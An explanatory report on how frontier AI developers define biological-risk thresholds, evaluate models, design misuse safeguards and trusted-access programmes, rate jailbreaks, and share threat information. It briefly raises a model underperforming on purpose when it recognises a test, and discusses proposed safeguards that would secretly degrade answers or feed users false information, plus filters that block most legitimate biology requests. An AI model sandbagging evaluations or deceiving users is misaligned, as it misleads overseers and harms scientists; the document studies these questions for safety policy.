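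| Microsoft | Someone with a science education ("High"), or with little skill ("Critical") | "Meaningful uplift" ("High"), or significantly lower barriers ("Critical") | Not stated | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

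The "non-expert" in Anthropic's definition has a degree, and the one in OpenAI's has some relevant training, so neither is a layperson. Google DeepMind's definition concerns a lack of resources rather than a lack of skill. A model might help a biology graduate a great deal but barely help someone who has never worked in a laboratory, so two companies could reach different conclusions about it even if they agreed on the facts.

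The companies' thresholds also require different outcomes. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it enables a novice to create a threat, but it meets Amazon's only if it enables a novice to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon's is harder to meet in this respect because an attacker can fail at each stage. The companies also use different labels for similar thresholds. Microsoft uses "Critical" for help to low-skilled people with known threats, which is close to what OpenAI calls "High".

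OpenAI has kept the same definition of dangerous ability but now counts much less harm as severe. The definition of "High" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a month before the Forum's brief, reappears word for word as "Tier 2" in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer document, severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

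Anthropic has changed its definition. In May 2025, its threshold, then called CBRN-3, applied to people with money, up to a year and no initial specialised expertise. Anthropic compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits all of those conditions. It also no longer covers nuclear or radiological weapons, and it now requires that people could both acquire and deploy a weapon, whereas help with either was enough before. The loss of the 2023 baseline matters most to outsiders, who can no longer tell from the threshold what a control group should have access to.

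### Why the baseline matters

In this invented example, researchers give novices a difficult laboratory task, and 15% succeed with a new model. The researchers also measure how many succeed without it, using three different sets of resources.

| Resources without the new model | Success without it | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 4% | 15% | 11 points |
| Online resources of 2023 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
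| Everything available today | 12% | 15% | 3 points |

If every company considered an eight-point gain significant, the model would cross OpenAI's threshold, which uses 2021 tools as its baseline, and Anthropic's May 2025 threshold. It would not cross Amazon's, which compares the model with what is publicly available now.

Using today's resources as the baseline can hide a large increase in danger that happens in small steps. Suppose 4% of novices succeed at first, and each of five successive models adds three percentage points. No model reaches the eight-point threshold when compared with the one before, but after the fifth, 19% of novices succeed. The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and considers it the main reason to fix the baseline to a particular year.

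A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. In the example, a novice can already reach 12% without the new model, perhaps by using an older, free one from another developer. Compared with 2021, that older model also gives a gain of eight points and crosses the threshold. As tools improve, every competent model eventually crosses a fixed threshold, which then no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest. Strict safeguards on the new model would prevent less harm than the 11-point gain suggests, since people could use the free one instead.

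Comparing a model with today's resources is the better way to decide how much harm its release would cause. Governments planning defences need to know how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, and a fixed-year baseline is better for that. A company could report both comparisons, but recreating the internet of 2021 for a control group is hard because search engines now include AI-written answers and much of the material online is new.

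The baseline also affects how large a study has to be. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 2,000 in each group to detect the difference between 12% and 15%. A company that compares its model with everything available today could therefore run a fairly large trial and still miss a real difference.

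The Forum left the choice of baseline open in May 2025. A month later, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still described the choice as an unresolved problem that might benefit from common industry practice.

### What counts as "significant"

Every company's definition depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none in the table includes a number. The Forum acknowledges that this leaves the decision to each developer's judgment and makes it harder to compare companies. It suggests that agreeing on what "significant" means would be useful, but doesn't propose a definition.

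A numerical threshold for "significant" uplift would be hard to choose, partly because a gain can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% adds only 0.3 percentage points but makes success four times as likely. One that raises it from 12% to 15% adds 3 points but makes success only 25% more likely. Which is worse depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would cause, the same quantities that make risk thresholds impractical. The companies avoided estimating these quantities openly by choosing capability thresholds, but anyone who decides that an uplift is "significant" still assumes something about them.

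### How companies combine the evidence

No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, so the Forum recommends that companies consider several kinds of evidence together. It lists five abilities that would be strong signs if a model performed them much better than the baseline resources:

- generating or assessing ideas through expert-level scientific reasoning
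- helping someone acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation, for example by troubleshooting
- helping with release or deployment
- carrying out biological research by itself

The Forum considers benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks useful for testing a model's knowledge and its ability to do research independently. It considers red-team exercises with experts suitable for testing the model's ideas, and controlled studies suitable for testing whether a novice can troubleshoot with the model's help.

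The list doesn't fit the non-expert threshold perfectly. One of the Forum's examples of expert-level reasoning is predicting the results of unpublished experiments, but OpenAI uses tests of that kind for its higher threshold, "Critical". The same result could therefore count towards different thresholds depending on whose approach a company followed.

OpenAI tests its models in two stages. It first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold. A high score doesn't establish that it has, so OpenAI then also considers slower evidence, such as red-team exercises by experts and outside evaluations, and makes an overall judgment. It treats the ability it finds in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

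A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one, as an invented example shows. Before testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is over the threshold. It runs a test that 90% of models over the threshold would pass, as would 50% of models below it. If the model fails, that chance drops to about 5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 31%. Passing two more tests of the same quality would raise it to 59% if the tests were independent. Three multiple-choice tests of virology are not independent, because a model that has memorised a lot of virology will pass all three. This is a good reason for the Forum's advice to use different kinds of evidence.

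The brief does not recommend a probability at which a company should act, and the Forum says it is unclear what combination of evidence is enough. Its members decide for themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. In its 2026 policy, the company says it can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has a reasonable argument for this, since tests go out of date quickly and a model can pass an old one without being dangerous. But outsiders can check a score against a published number much more easily than they can check a judgment.

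### Experts and state programmes

The members fully agree only that it is important to measure how much models help people with little skill. One reason to worry about such people is that there are so many of them. Anthropic explained its 2025 threshold by saying that the danger came from large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. Experts are much rarer, but they need less help and could do more damage with it.

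Several companies therefore have a second threshold for models that help skilled people. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Microsoft's "Medium" threshold is much lower, requiring only "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat.

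In May 2025, Anthropic's second threshold, CBRN-4, concerned state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. A model could reach it by substantially accelerating such a programme's existing work. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026 to track the threat more closely. Under the current policy, a model must enable a well-funded team to do work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The resulting weapon must also be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

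This is a higher bar than the May 2025 one, because a model that only made an expert team faster would no longer reach it. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers is compatible with its later judgment that Mythos 5.1 is below "CB-2", because a model can give significant help without replacing a specialist. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the 2025 wording. A narrower definition may describe the threat more accurately, but it is also more convenient for a company that wants to release a product.

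### Decisions about particular models

Anthropic turned on its stricter "ASL-3" protections for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which summarizes a company announcement. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold but could no longer rule it out, and described the step as a precaution.

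OpenAI followed within two months. In June 2025, its executives said they expected coming models to reach "High" in biology. OpenAI's threshold concerns people with some relevant training, although Fortune (2025) described the danger as people with no scientific background making weapons. On 17 July, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its users, as "High". This too was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice. The company has since added this principle to its framework, where it explains that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

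In August 2025, Google took the more limited step of reporting that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level for CBRN weapons. Google sets this level below the threshold itself so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold.

By 2026, OpenAI was applying "High" to whole families of models. It treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" in biology in July, and did the same for GPT-6 Astra in September. Its wording became firmer in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had "determined" that both new models "meet" the "High" threshold, where it had earlier written of "treating" models as "High". The new wording need not reflect stronger evidence, since Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that scores on the tests for "High" had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra.

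The important decision for new OpenAI models is now whether they have reached "Critical". Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas "High" requires safeguards before release. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent automatic stop at its threshold for new weapons. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, classes this as a commitment that holds whatever competitors do. Anthropic lists stronger measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow them alone.

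The evidence that GPT-6 Astra was below "Critical" came largely from tests that stand in for dangerous design work. In one, the model had to predict which mutations would appear next as viruses that infect bacteria evolved over 30 days. OpenAI set the threshold at an error score of 9.40 (lower is better) after internal discussions, a survey of 14 outside experts and a comparison with a simpler prediction method. Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained without refusals scored 12.58. In another prediction task, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra scored 0.42, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.43.

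These scores are well short of the thresholds, and the second suggests no progress between the two models. SecureBio's tests of the same model suggested that it had improved at doing biological work by itself. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models it had seen produce usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. Neither result shows that Astra could help create a new threat, but a company that used tests like SecureBio's to track "Critical" would have seen progress toward that level that OpenAI's prediction task did not show.

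The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is similar. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability rather than a distinct step up. Mowshowitz noted slight progress on OpenAI's tests for the "Critical" level and doubted that the model had reached it. He was not fully confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

Treating a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear is sensible, and it lets developers apply safeguards without waiting for proof. But it also makes the label "High" a poor guide to how much a model helps novices, because the label covers both a model that could almost be ruled out as dangerous and one that would greatly help an attacker.

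### Did the Forum create the consensus?

The dates suggest that the Forum mostly recorded an agreement its members had already reached. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. By November 2024, the Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* already described capability thresholds as current best practice. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, in time for the next summit, in Paris. The Forum's brief on biological thresholds, published on 12 May 2025, drew its shared threshold from those six companies' documents.

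The companies also appear to have learned from one another directly. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. In the announcement that MarketNews summarised, Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The Seoul commitments gave all six companies the same deadline.

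The Forum may still have had some influence before May 2025. Its members' staff had been meeting to discuss biological risk, and OpenAI names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when assessing risks. No public record shows whether those discussions changed the wording of any threshold.

The brief does not seem to have brought the companies' later frameworks closer together on the points it left open. OpenAI still uses a 2021 baseline, while Anthropic has removed the baseline from its threshold for known weapons. Neither company has defined "significant" numerically.

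## Safeguards against biological misuse, including by AI agents

Once a company treats a model as "High" or its equivalent, it has to choose safeguards that stop attackers but keep the model useful to scientists. The members' frameworks list general measures, such as training a model to refuse, but in 2025 they did not specify which suit biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts these safeguards into five groups by function and describes each technique's biological use and known limits.

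### Five functions

A company can limit what a model is able to do, mainly through *data filtering*. Before training, the company uses keywords or an AI classifier to find and remove documents on subjects such as weapons development. A user who gets past every other safeguard can then get less of this information from the model. But much of that knowledge is dual-use, so filtering can make a model worse at legitimate biology. Filtering can also fail because a model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless documents. Developers of biological tools increasingly filter their data too. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

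Some safeguards change how a model responds but leave its knowledge in place. In *refusal training*, a company trains the model to imitate example answers, including refusals, or rewards it for answers that human reviewers prefer. The model learns to decline requests for help with a biological weapon, but it may also refuse a scientist's question that resembles an attacker's. Because the knowledge remains, refusals are less dependable in models that outsiders can download or retrain.

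Companies also use *automated monitoring*, in which a second AI system reads requests to a model and its answers, and blocks those that seem to involve, for example, work on a dangerous pathogen. These filters wrongly block some scientific questions and can miss harm that isn't apparent from one exchange. Some companies therefore look for suspicious patterns over time, although this raises privacy concerns and can flag innocent research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes the accounts that Anthropic blocked in 2026, whose users had reportedly hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether these researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

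Access controls depend on who the user is. A company can ask people to prove their identity before they use certain capabilities, which makes users accountable and may deter some attackers. The checks take time and exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and an attacker may present a false identity.

Finally, AI developers can support defences that other organisations run. The most important is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each customer and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, an attacker used. It can add delays and paperwork for honest laboratories, and it depends on the quality of the database. No law required it when the Forum wrote the brief, so some sellers did not screen. AI developers can tell sellers about new kinds of misuse and help build better screening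 software. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes work on a watermark for biological sequences that the company's AI generates, which could help sellers recognise risky orders. The watermark would not cover sequences from developers that don't use it.

The Forum marked each technique that AI companies apply themselves to show how many members' frameworks mentioned it, but it did not mark defences outside the companies.

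| Mark in July 2025 | Techniques |
|---|---|
| In all six frameworks | Training on example answers and human preferences; automated monitoring of requests and answers |
| In some frameworks | Data filtering; training with feedback from another AI model; specially trained filters; monitoring users over time; gradual release; blocking users in sanctioned countries |
| In some frameworks, but experimental | Removing particular knowledge after training |
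| Experimental or proposed | Training on attempts to defeat safeguards; specialised models without dangerous knowledge; teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures; secretly slowing or degrading answers; limiting some capabilities to particular users; checking identity; controlling a model's use of biological tools |

The marks show how common a technique was, not how well it works. Two of the experimental ideas would deliberately deceive users, by giving them false information or by secretly making answers worse. The argument for secrecy is that an open refusal alerts an attacker, who may change approach and become harder to detect. But a scientist may waste months on a plausible wrong answer, when a refusal would have let them look elsewhere.

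### Why the companies use several layers

The Forum recommends using several safeguards that fail for different reasons, but it recommends no particular combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which stops 80% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of attempts get past all three. If every attempt that gets past one also gets past the others, 20% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Refusal training and an automated filter may miss the same attempts if a company builds both from similar models. DNA screening checks a physical order instead of a conversation, so it is more likely to catch what they miss. Adding safeguards also blocks more legitimate requests. If each of the three independently blocks 1% of them, together they block about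 3%.

Another reason the Forum gives for outside defences is that a company's own safeguards may not matter for long. As training gets cheaper, other developers can build equally capable models without safeguards. An attacker who uses one of these models still has to obtain biological materials.

The brief advises companies to choose safeguards for specific threats and to test them, both individually and together, after installing them. It does not specify what counts as passing those tests.

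### What a filter costs legitimate researchers

Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, a company receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses five and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so about one in 106 blocked requests is harmful.

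The filter has a low error rate, but because there are almost 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It would be easy to justify if the harmful request might have led to a pandemic, but hard to justify if the person asking had no realistic chance of hurting anyone. A looser filter might block only 0.1% of harmless requests but catch 80% of harmful ones. It would block about 9,000 fewer harmless requests and let 15 more harmful ones through.

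Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's decision to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic knew that most of the people affected would be honest, but waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The filter sent blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users usually got a weaker answer instead of no answer.

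Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter. On 7 August 2026, it announced that the new version had reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

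In the announcement, Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it does not say how many the filter misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 85% reduction came entirely from more accurate filtering or partly from accepting more risk.

### Trusted access

*Trusted access* means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose a company has checked. It can reduce the number of honest people a filter blocks without loosening the filter for everyone.

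In the invented example, suppose verified scientists send 80% of the legitimate requests that the strict filter blocks and, because vetting is imperfect, two of the 100 harmful requests. If the company exempts these scientists from the filter, the results change as follows.

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for everyone | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
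| Looser filter for everyone | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Strict filter, with verified scientists exempt | 93 | 7 | 2,000 |

Trusted access gives most of the benefit of the looser filter while missing far fewer harmful requests. The result depends on how well the company vets users. If verified users sent 20 of the harmful requests instead of two, the company would stop only 76, fewer than with the looser filter. The harmful users who pass the vetting may also be the most skilled.

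In July 2025, the Forum still marked identity checks as experimental or proposed. In 2026, at least three members gave selected biologists special access to their models.

OpenAI has several programmes. The least specialised covers its main models, under terms set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An organisation has to prove its identity and show that its research fits its institutional mission. Permitted work includes vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised scientific education. OpenAI also asks organisations to have controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access, and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

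OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The programme gives selected institutions that already have service agreements access to models that can answer questions on dual-use subjects in more detail but still block help with weapons. In April 2026, OpenAI also began offering GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences, to selected organisations. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the company opened early access to US federal agencies for biodefence a month later.

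Anthropic worked with the US government on access for biologists and had enrolled its first participants by August. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals versions of its models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can apply for that model, which is the same as Claude Fable 5.2 apart from its safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. On a general test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and the gap came from tasks where the safeguards intervened. This small gap is weak evidence of how much the safeguards hinder virologists, whose whole field may be blocked.

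Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest systems to speed up the design of vaccines and other countermeasures. Its announcement mainly describes what partners will do with the models and does not state the requirements for access.

These programmes favour established institutions, which have compliance staff and existing contracts. A small laboratory or an independent scientist may have equally good reasons to use the models but find it harder to prove them. None of the Forum's briefs on biology sets a common standard for vetting, so each company decides for itself whom to trust.

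### Agents that operate biological tools

Most of these safeguards were easier to design for chatbots than for AI agents, which can plan a task, write and run code, operate other software and act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026, considers what could happen when agents operate biological tools.

One concern is that agents could make biological tools easier for novices to use. Many of these tools require a person to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret technical results, and an agent could do much of this work. This would increase the danger even if the agent did not advance biology, because more people would have access to abilities that experts already have.

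The concern about experts is that agents will enable them to cause greater harm than they otherwise could. An agent might find patterns in biological data that people would miss, search through many more designs, or combine several tools in a long project. The Forum also considers a more distant possibility, that agents will do biological work with so little human involvement that people struggle to notice or stop a harmful project.

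Evidence about the most that AI agents can do in biology comes largely from legitimate tasks. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, on a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, a skill useful in drug development. The improvement shows that agents are getting better at biological design, but not that they could design a new weapon, which would also have to work outside a computer.

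Safeguards inside a single biological tool are not enough to prevent misuse. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that barriers toolmakers could build in against dangerous assistance from AI were ineffective against current agents. A toolmaker also sees only what happens in its own software, while an agent may use several tools in one project.

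The Forum wants safeguards on the AI model, the software that lets it act, the biological tool and the computers on which they run. For higher-risk work, companies could limit access, require extra authorisation, keep logs and have a person review what the agent does. Monitoring also has to change, because a filter that checks only conversations may miss warning signs in the code an agent runs, the data it opens or the order in which it uses its tools. Companies may struggle to find enough examples of such behaviour to train a filter.

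In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose extending a form of tiered trusted access to the tools themselves. They argue that this would also give toolmakers a basis for overseeing how people use their software. But the Forum can't arrange this alone, because most toolmakers are not members.

### Can agents choose and use the tools?

The Forum's concern about novices rests partly on a study from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models released between February and April 2026. The agents could manage many of the first steps, but not reliably.

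In one part of the study, agents with web access answered 61 questions about which biological tool to use. Of these, 32 were about a general function, such as designing a protein, and 29 described a particular project with some potential for harm. The researchers asked every question both with a list of 53 tools to choose from and with no options, and ran each three times per model.

Six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the multiple-choice questions about general functions, compared with the few per cent expected from random guessing. All seven did worse on the questions about particular projects. Refusals explain some of the drop, but agents that answered nearly every question also did worse. The project questions may have been harder, since the researchers wrote separate questions for the two sets.

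In the other part, agents had to operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of changes in viral proteins and one that redesigns proteins. They had to navigate the software, prepare the right data and produce a result. Agents had ten attempts at each version of the prediction task. Those that agreed to do it could generally complete it, but most did not succeed every time, often because of a single mistake in calculation or data handling. RAND thinks a person checking the work might catch many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool, but did not test this.

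The researchers also gave the agents instructions with increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users with more expertise. The extra detail did not reliably improve the results on these simple tasks, which gives some support to the concern that agents lower barriers for users who know little biology.

The study does not show that agents can help a novice make a weapon. It had no human participants, so it could not measure how much agents add to a person's abilities. The researchers did no laboratory work and did not check whether the redesigned proteins would function. They concluded that agents' design abilities deserve more targeted testing.

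Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the viral task, or ran into their companies' filters, so often that RAND could not properly assess them. The three models that anyone can download, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, all come from Chinese developers. They refused much less and did about as well as the others on the questions about general functions. The test therefore shows that Forum members' safeguards have a real effect but leave much of the field uncovered, since four of the seven models, the three Chinese ones and xAI's Grok 4.3, came from companies outside the Forum. RAND also considers refusals a brittle defence.

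### Shared guidance on dual-use requests

Members of the Frontier Model Forum could improve their filters by testing them on the same requests. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum announced that it had built resources from material that members exchange under their information-sharing agreement. These resources include datasets for testing models and documents on emerging practices for how models should respond to dual-use biology and cyber requests.

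The Forum did not say how many requests the datasets contain, which subjects they cover, who decided what the right responses were or which members use them. It promised more details later in 2026, but no title in its list of publications through the end of July describes these resources.

Publishing the test questions would create information hazards and let developers train their models to pass without making them safer in general. Neither concern applies to a basic description of the datasets or to a member's overall results.

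A common dataset could let companies measure both error rates in the filter example, but it would have to be fairly large. If a filter caught 95 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 89% to 98%. If it wrongly blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, the interval for that error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 5,000 to 18,000 wrongly blocked requests per million harmless ones.

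Agreeing on how a model should respond is harder. Everyone may want it to answer a school question about viruses and refuse to help with a weapon, but a detailed virology question may deserve different answers for a verified researcher and an anonymous user. If the Forum's documents specify how to handle such cases, they could make members' practices more alike than any of the public briefs could. Outsiders could tell whether this had happened if companies named the shared dataset in their system cards and reported both error rates.

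### A severity scale for cyber, but not for biology

The Forum has been more open about failures of cyber safeguards. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating *jailbreaks*, repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic and partners had published an early draft of a severity scale in July 2026. The Forum's version is open for public comment until 21 December 2026.

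Assessors score a jailbreak in four categories:

- how much capability a person gains from it
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

Assessors then combine the scores into an overall rating, which helps a company decide what to fix first. One jailbreak might be easy to find but produce only textbook information, while another is obscure but gives expert help. Without a common scale, two companies could reasonably disagree about which is worse. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework in the announcement, which includes no endorsement from Meta, the sixth member.

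The framework has no public equivalent for biology. The Forum presents the framework as covering cyber threats only, and the future work it describes there falls under its cyber and security programmes. Neither the Forum's biosafety thresholds nor its reporting tiers rank safeguard failures. Members exchange information about jailbreaks privately and may have an unpublished scale for biology.

The four cyber categories could in principle apply to biology, but the first would be much harder to score. A company can quickly and safely test whether a jailbreak helps a model break into a simulated computer network. Measuring how much a failed biological safeguard helps someone might require a controlled study with human participants, using harmless substitutes for the real task. Worked examples would help assessors apply the scale consistently, but they could also be information hazards. The Forum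 could still publish the categories and the rules for combining scores, and keep the examples within trusted networks.

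## How the companies share warnings with one another

The Forum's six members exchange jailbreaks and other sensitive findings under a voluntary agreement that all of them signed and the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. Its main value for biosecurity would be to let a company that notices a danger warn the others in time to prepare.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum and its members spent about a year settling the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They also held trial briefings on work that members had published, including jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse. Information has to fall into one of three categories:

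- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who may be behind them
- **Capabilities of concern:** a model's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons

A company that receives information may use it only to make AI safer or more secure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. The examples in this table are invented.

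| Permitted use | Example in biology |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Building a profile of a group that another member has blocked |
| Safe development of models | Writing training examples to fix a known gap in refusals |
| Incident response | Planning what to do if a particular jailbreak spreads |
| Model evaluations | Adding a rival's jailbreak to a company's own tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthening a filter against a known attack |
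| Safety research | Studying why one jailbreak works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Updating the rules staff follow when they review biology accounts |
| Monitoring and detection | Looking for the same pattern of misuse among a company's own users |
| Vulnerability assessments | Checking whether a company's own systems have the same weakness |

The restrictions protect intellectual property as well as the public. A company that explains how its model became dangerously good at biology may also reveal how to build a better product. Some of the permitted uses would be hard to police, because training data that fixes a safety problem can also improve a model in other ways. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property, but it hasn't described them. It has published only summaries of the agreement, so outsiders don't know how members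 check one another's use of the information or what happens to a member that misuses it.

The summaries include no requirement that a company act on a warning. Outside researchers already face this problem. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* says that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them, but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will do anything.

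### Why antitrust law matters

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that would weaken competition. Two companies that tell each other their planned prices can keep prices high without making a formal deal, so regulators are wary when rivals regularly exchange commercially sensitive information.

Safety information can be commercially sensitive too. If a company warns that its unreleased model has reached a dangerous level of ability in biology, its rivals learn something about its next product and perhaps when it will appear. They could use the warning to prepare their own safeguards. But if all six agreed to delay their models, or to stop serving virologists, customers would lose the benefit of competition between them, even if the public were safer. An agreement to refuse one particular customer would also be risky, because a court might treat it as a group boycott.

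Companies can lower their antitrust risk by exchanging technical facts instead of business plans and deciding separately how to respond. Cybersecurity offers a precedent in a 2014 joint policy statement from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) cites the statement as evidence that well-designed sharing can ease antitrust concerns. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at GovAI, also suggests that companies pool anonymised data in a separate body instead of giving it to one another. The Forum says its systems ensure antitrust compliance, but the 2014 statement was about cyber threats, so it offers less reassurance to a company sharing a warning about biology.

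Export control law is another obstacle because it restricts the transfer of information that could help someone build a weapon. A company that shares such information could face civil or criminal penalties. Hersman points out that silence is therefore the safer choice for a company's lawyers, even when another developer or a government needs the information.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

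In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is an ongoing, mostly voluntary exchange, often about dangers that haven't yet caused harm. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a government body after a specific event, usually required by law. *Incident response* is containing the event and recovering from it.

Suppose a jailbreak lets someone get dangerous biological advice from a model. The developer's engineers block the technique that night, which is incident response. The company sends the authorities a formal notice within the legal deadline, which is incident reporting. It also tells other developers about the technique so that they can test their own models, which is information sharing. The company could have shared the technique weeks earlier, when its own testers first found it, because information sharing doesn't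 require an incident.

The Forum's channel is only for sharing information. In slides it presented under the same title at a US government standards workshop, the Forum says it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum argues that badly designed reporting laws can damage voluntary sharing. If telling a rival about a near miss also created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share fewer near misses. A law that covered too many events would also bury serious reports under trivial ones, and a vague law would lead companies to report different things. The Forum therefore wants reporting laws to cover precisely defined events, with advice from the reporting companies on the definitions, and voluntary channels to handle lesser events.

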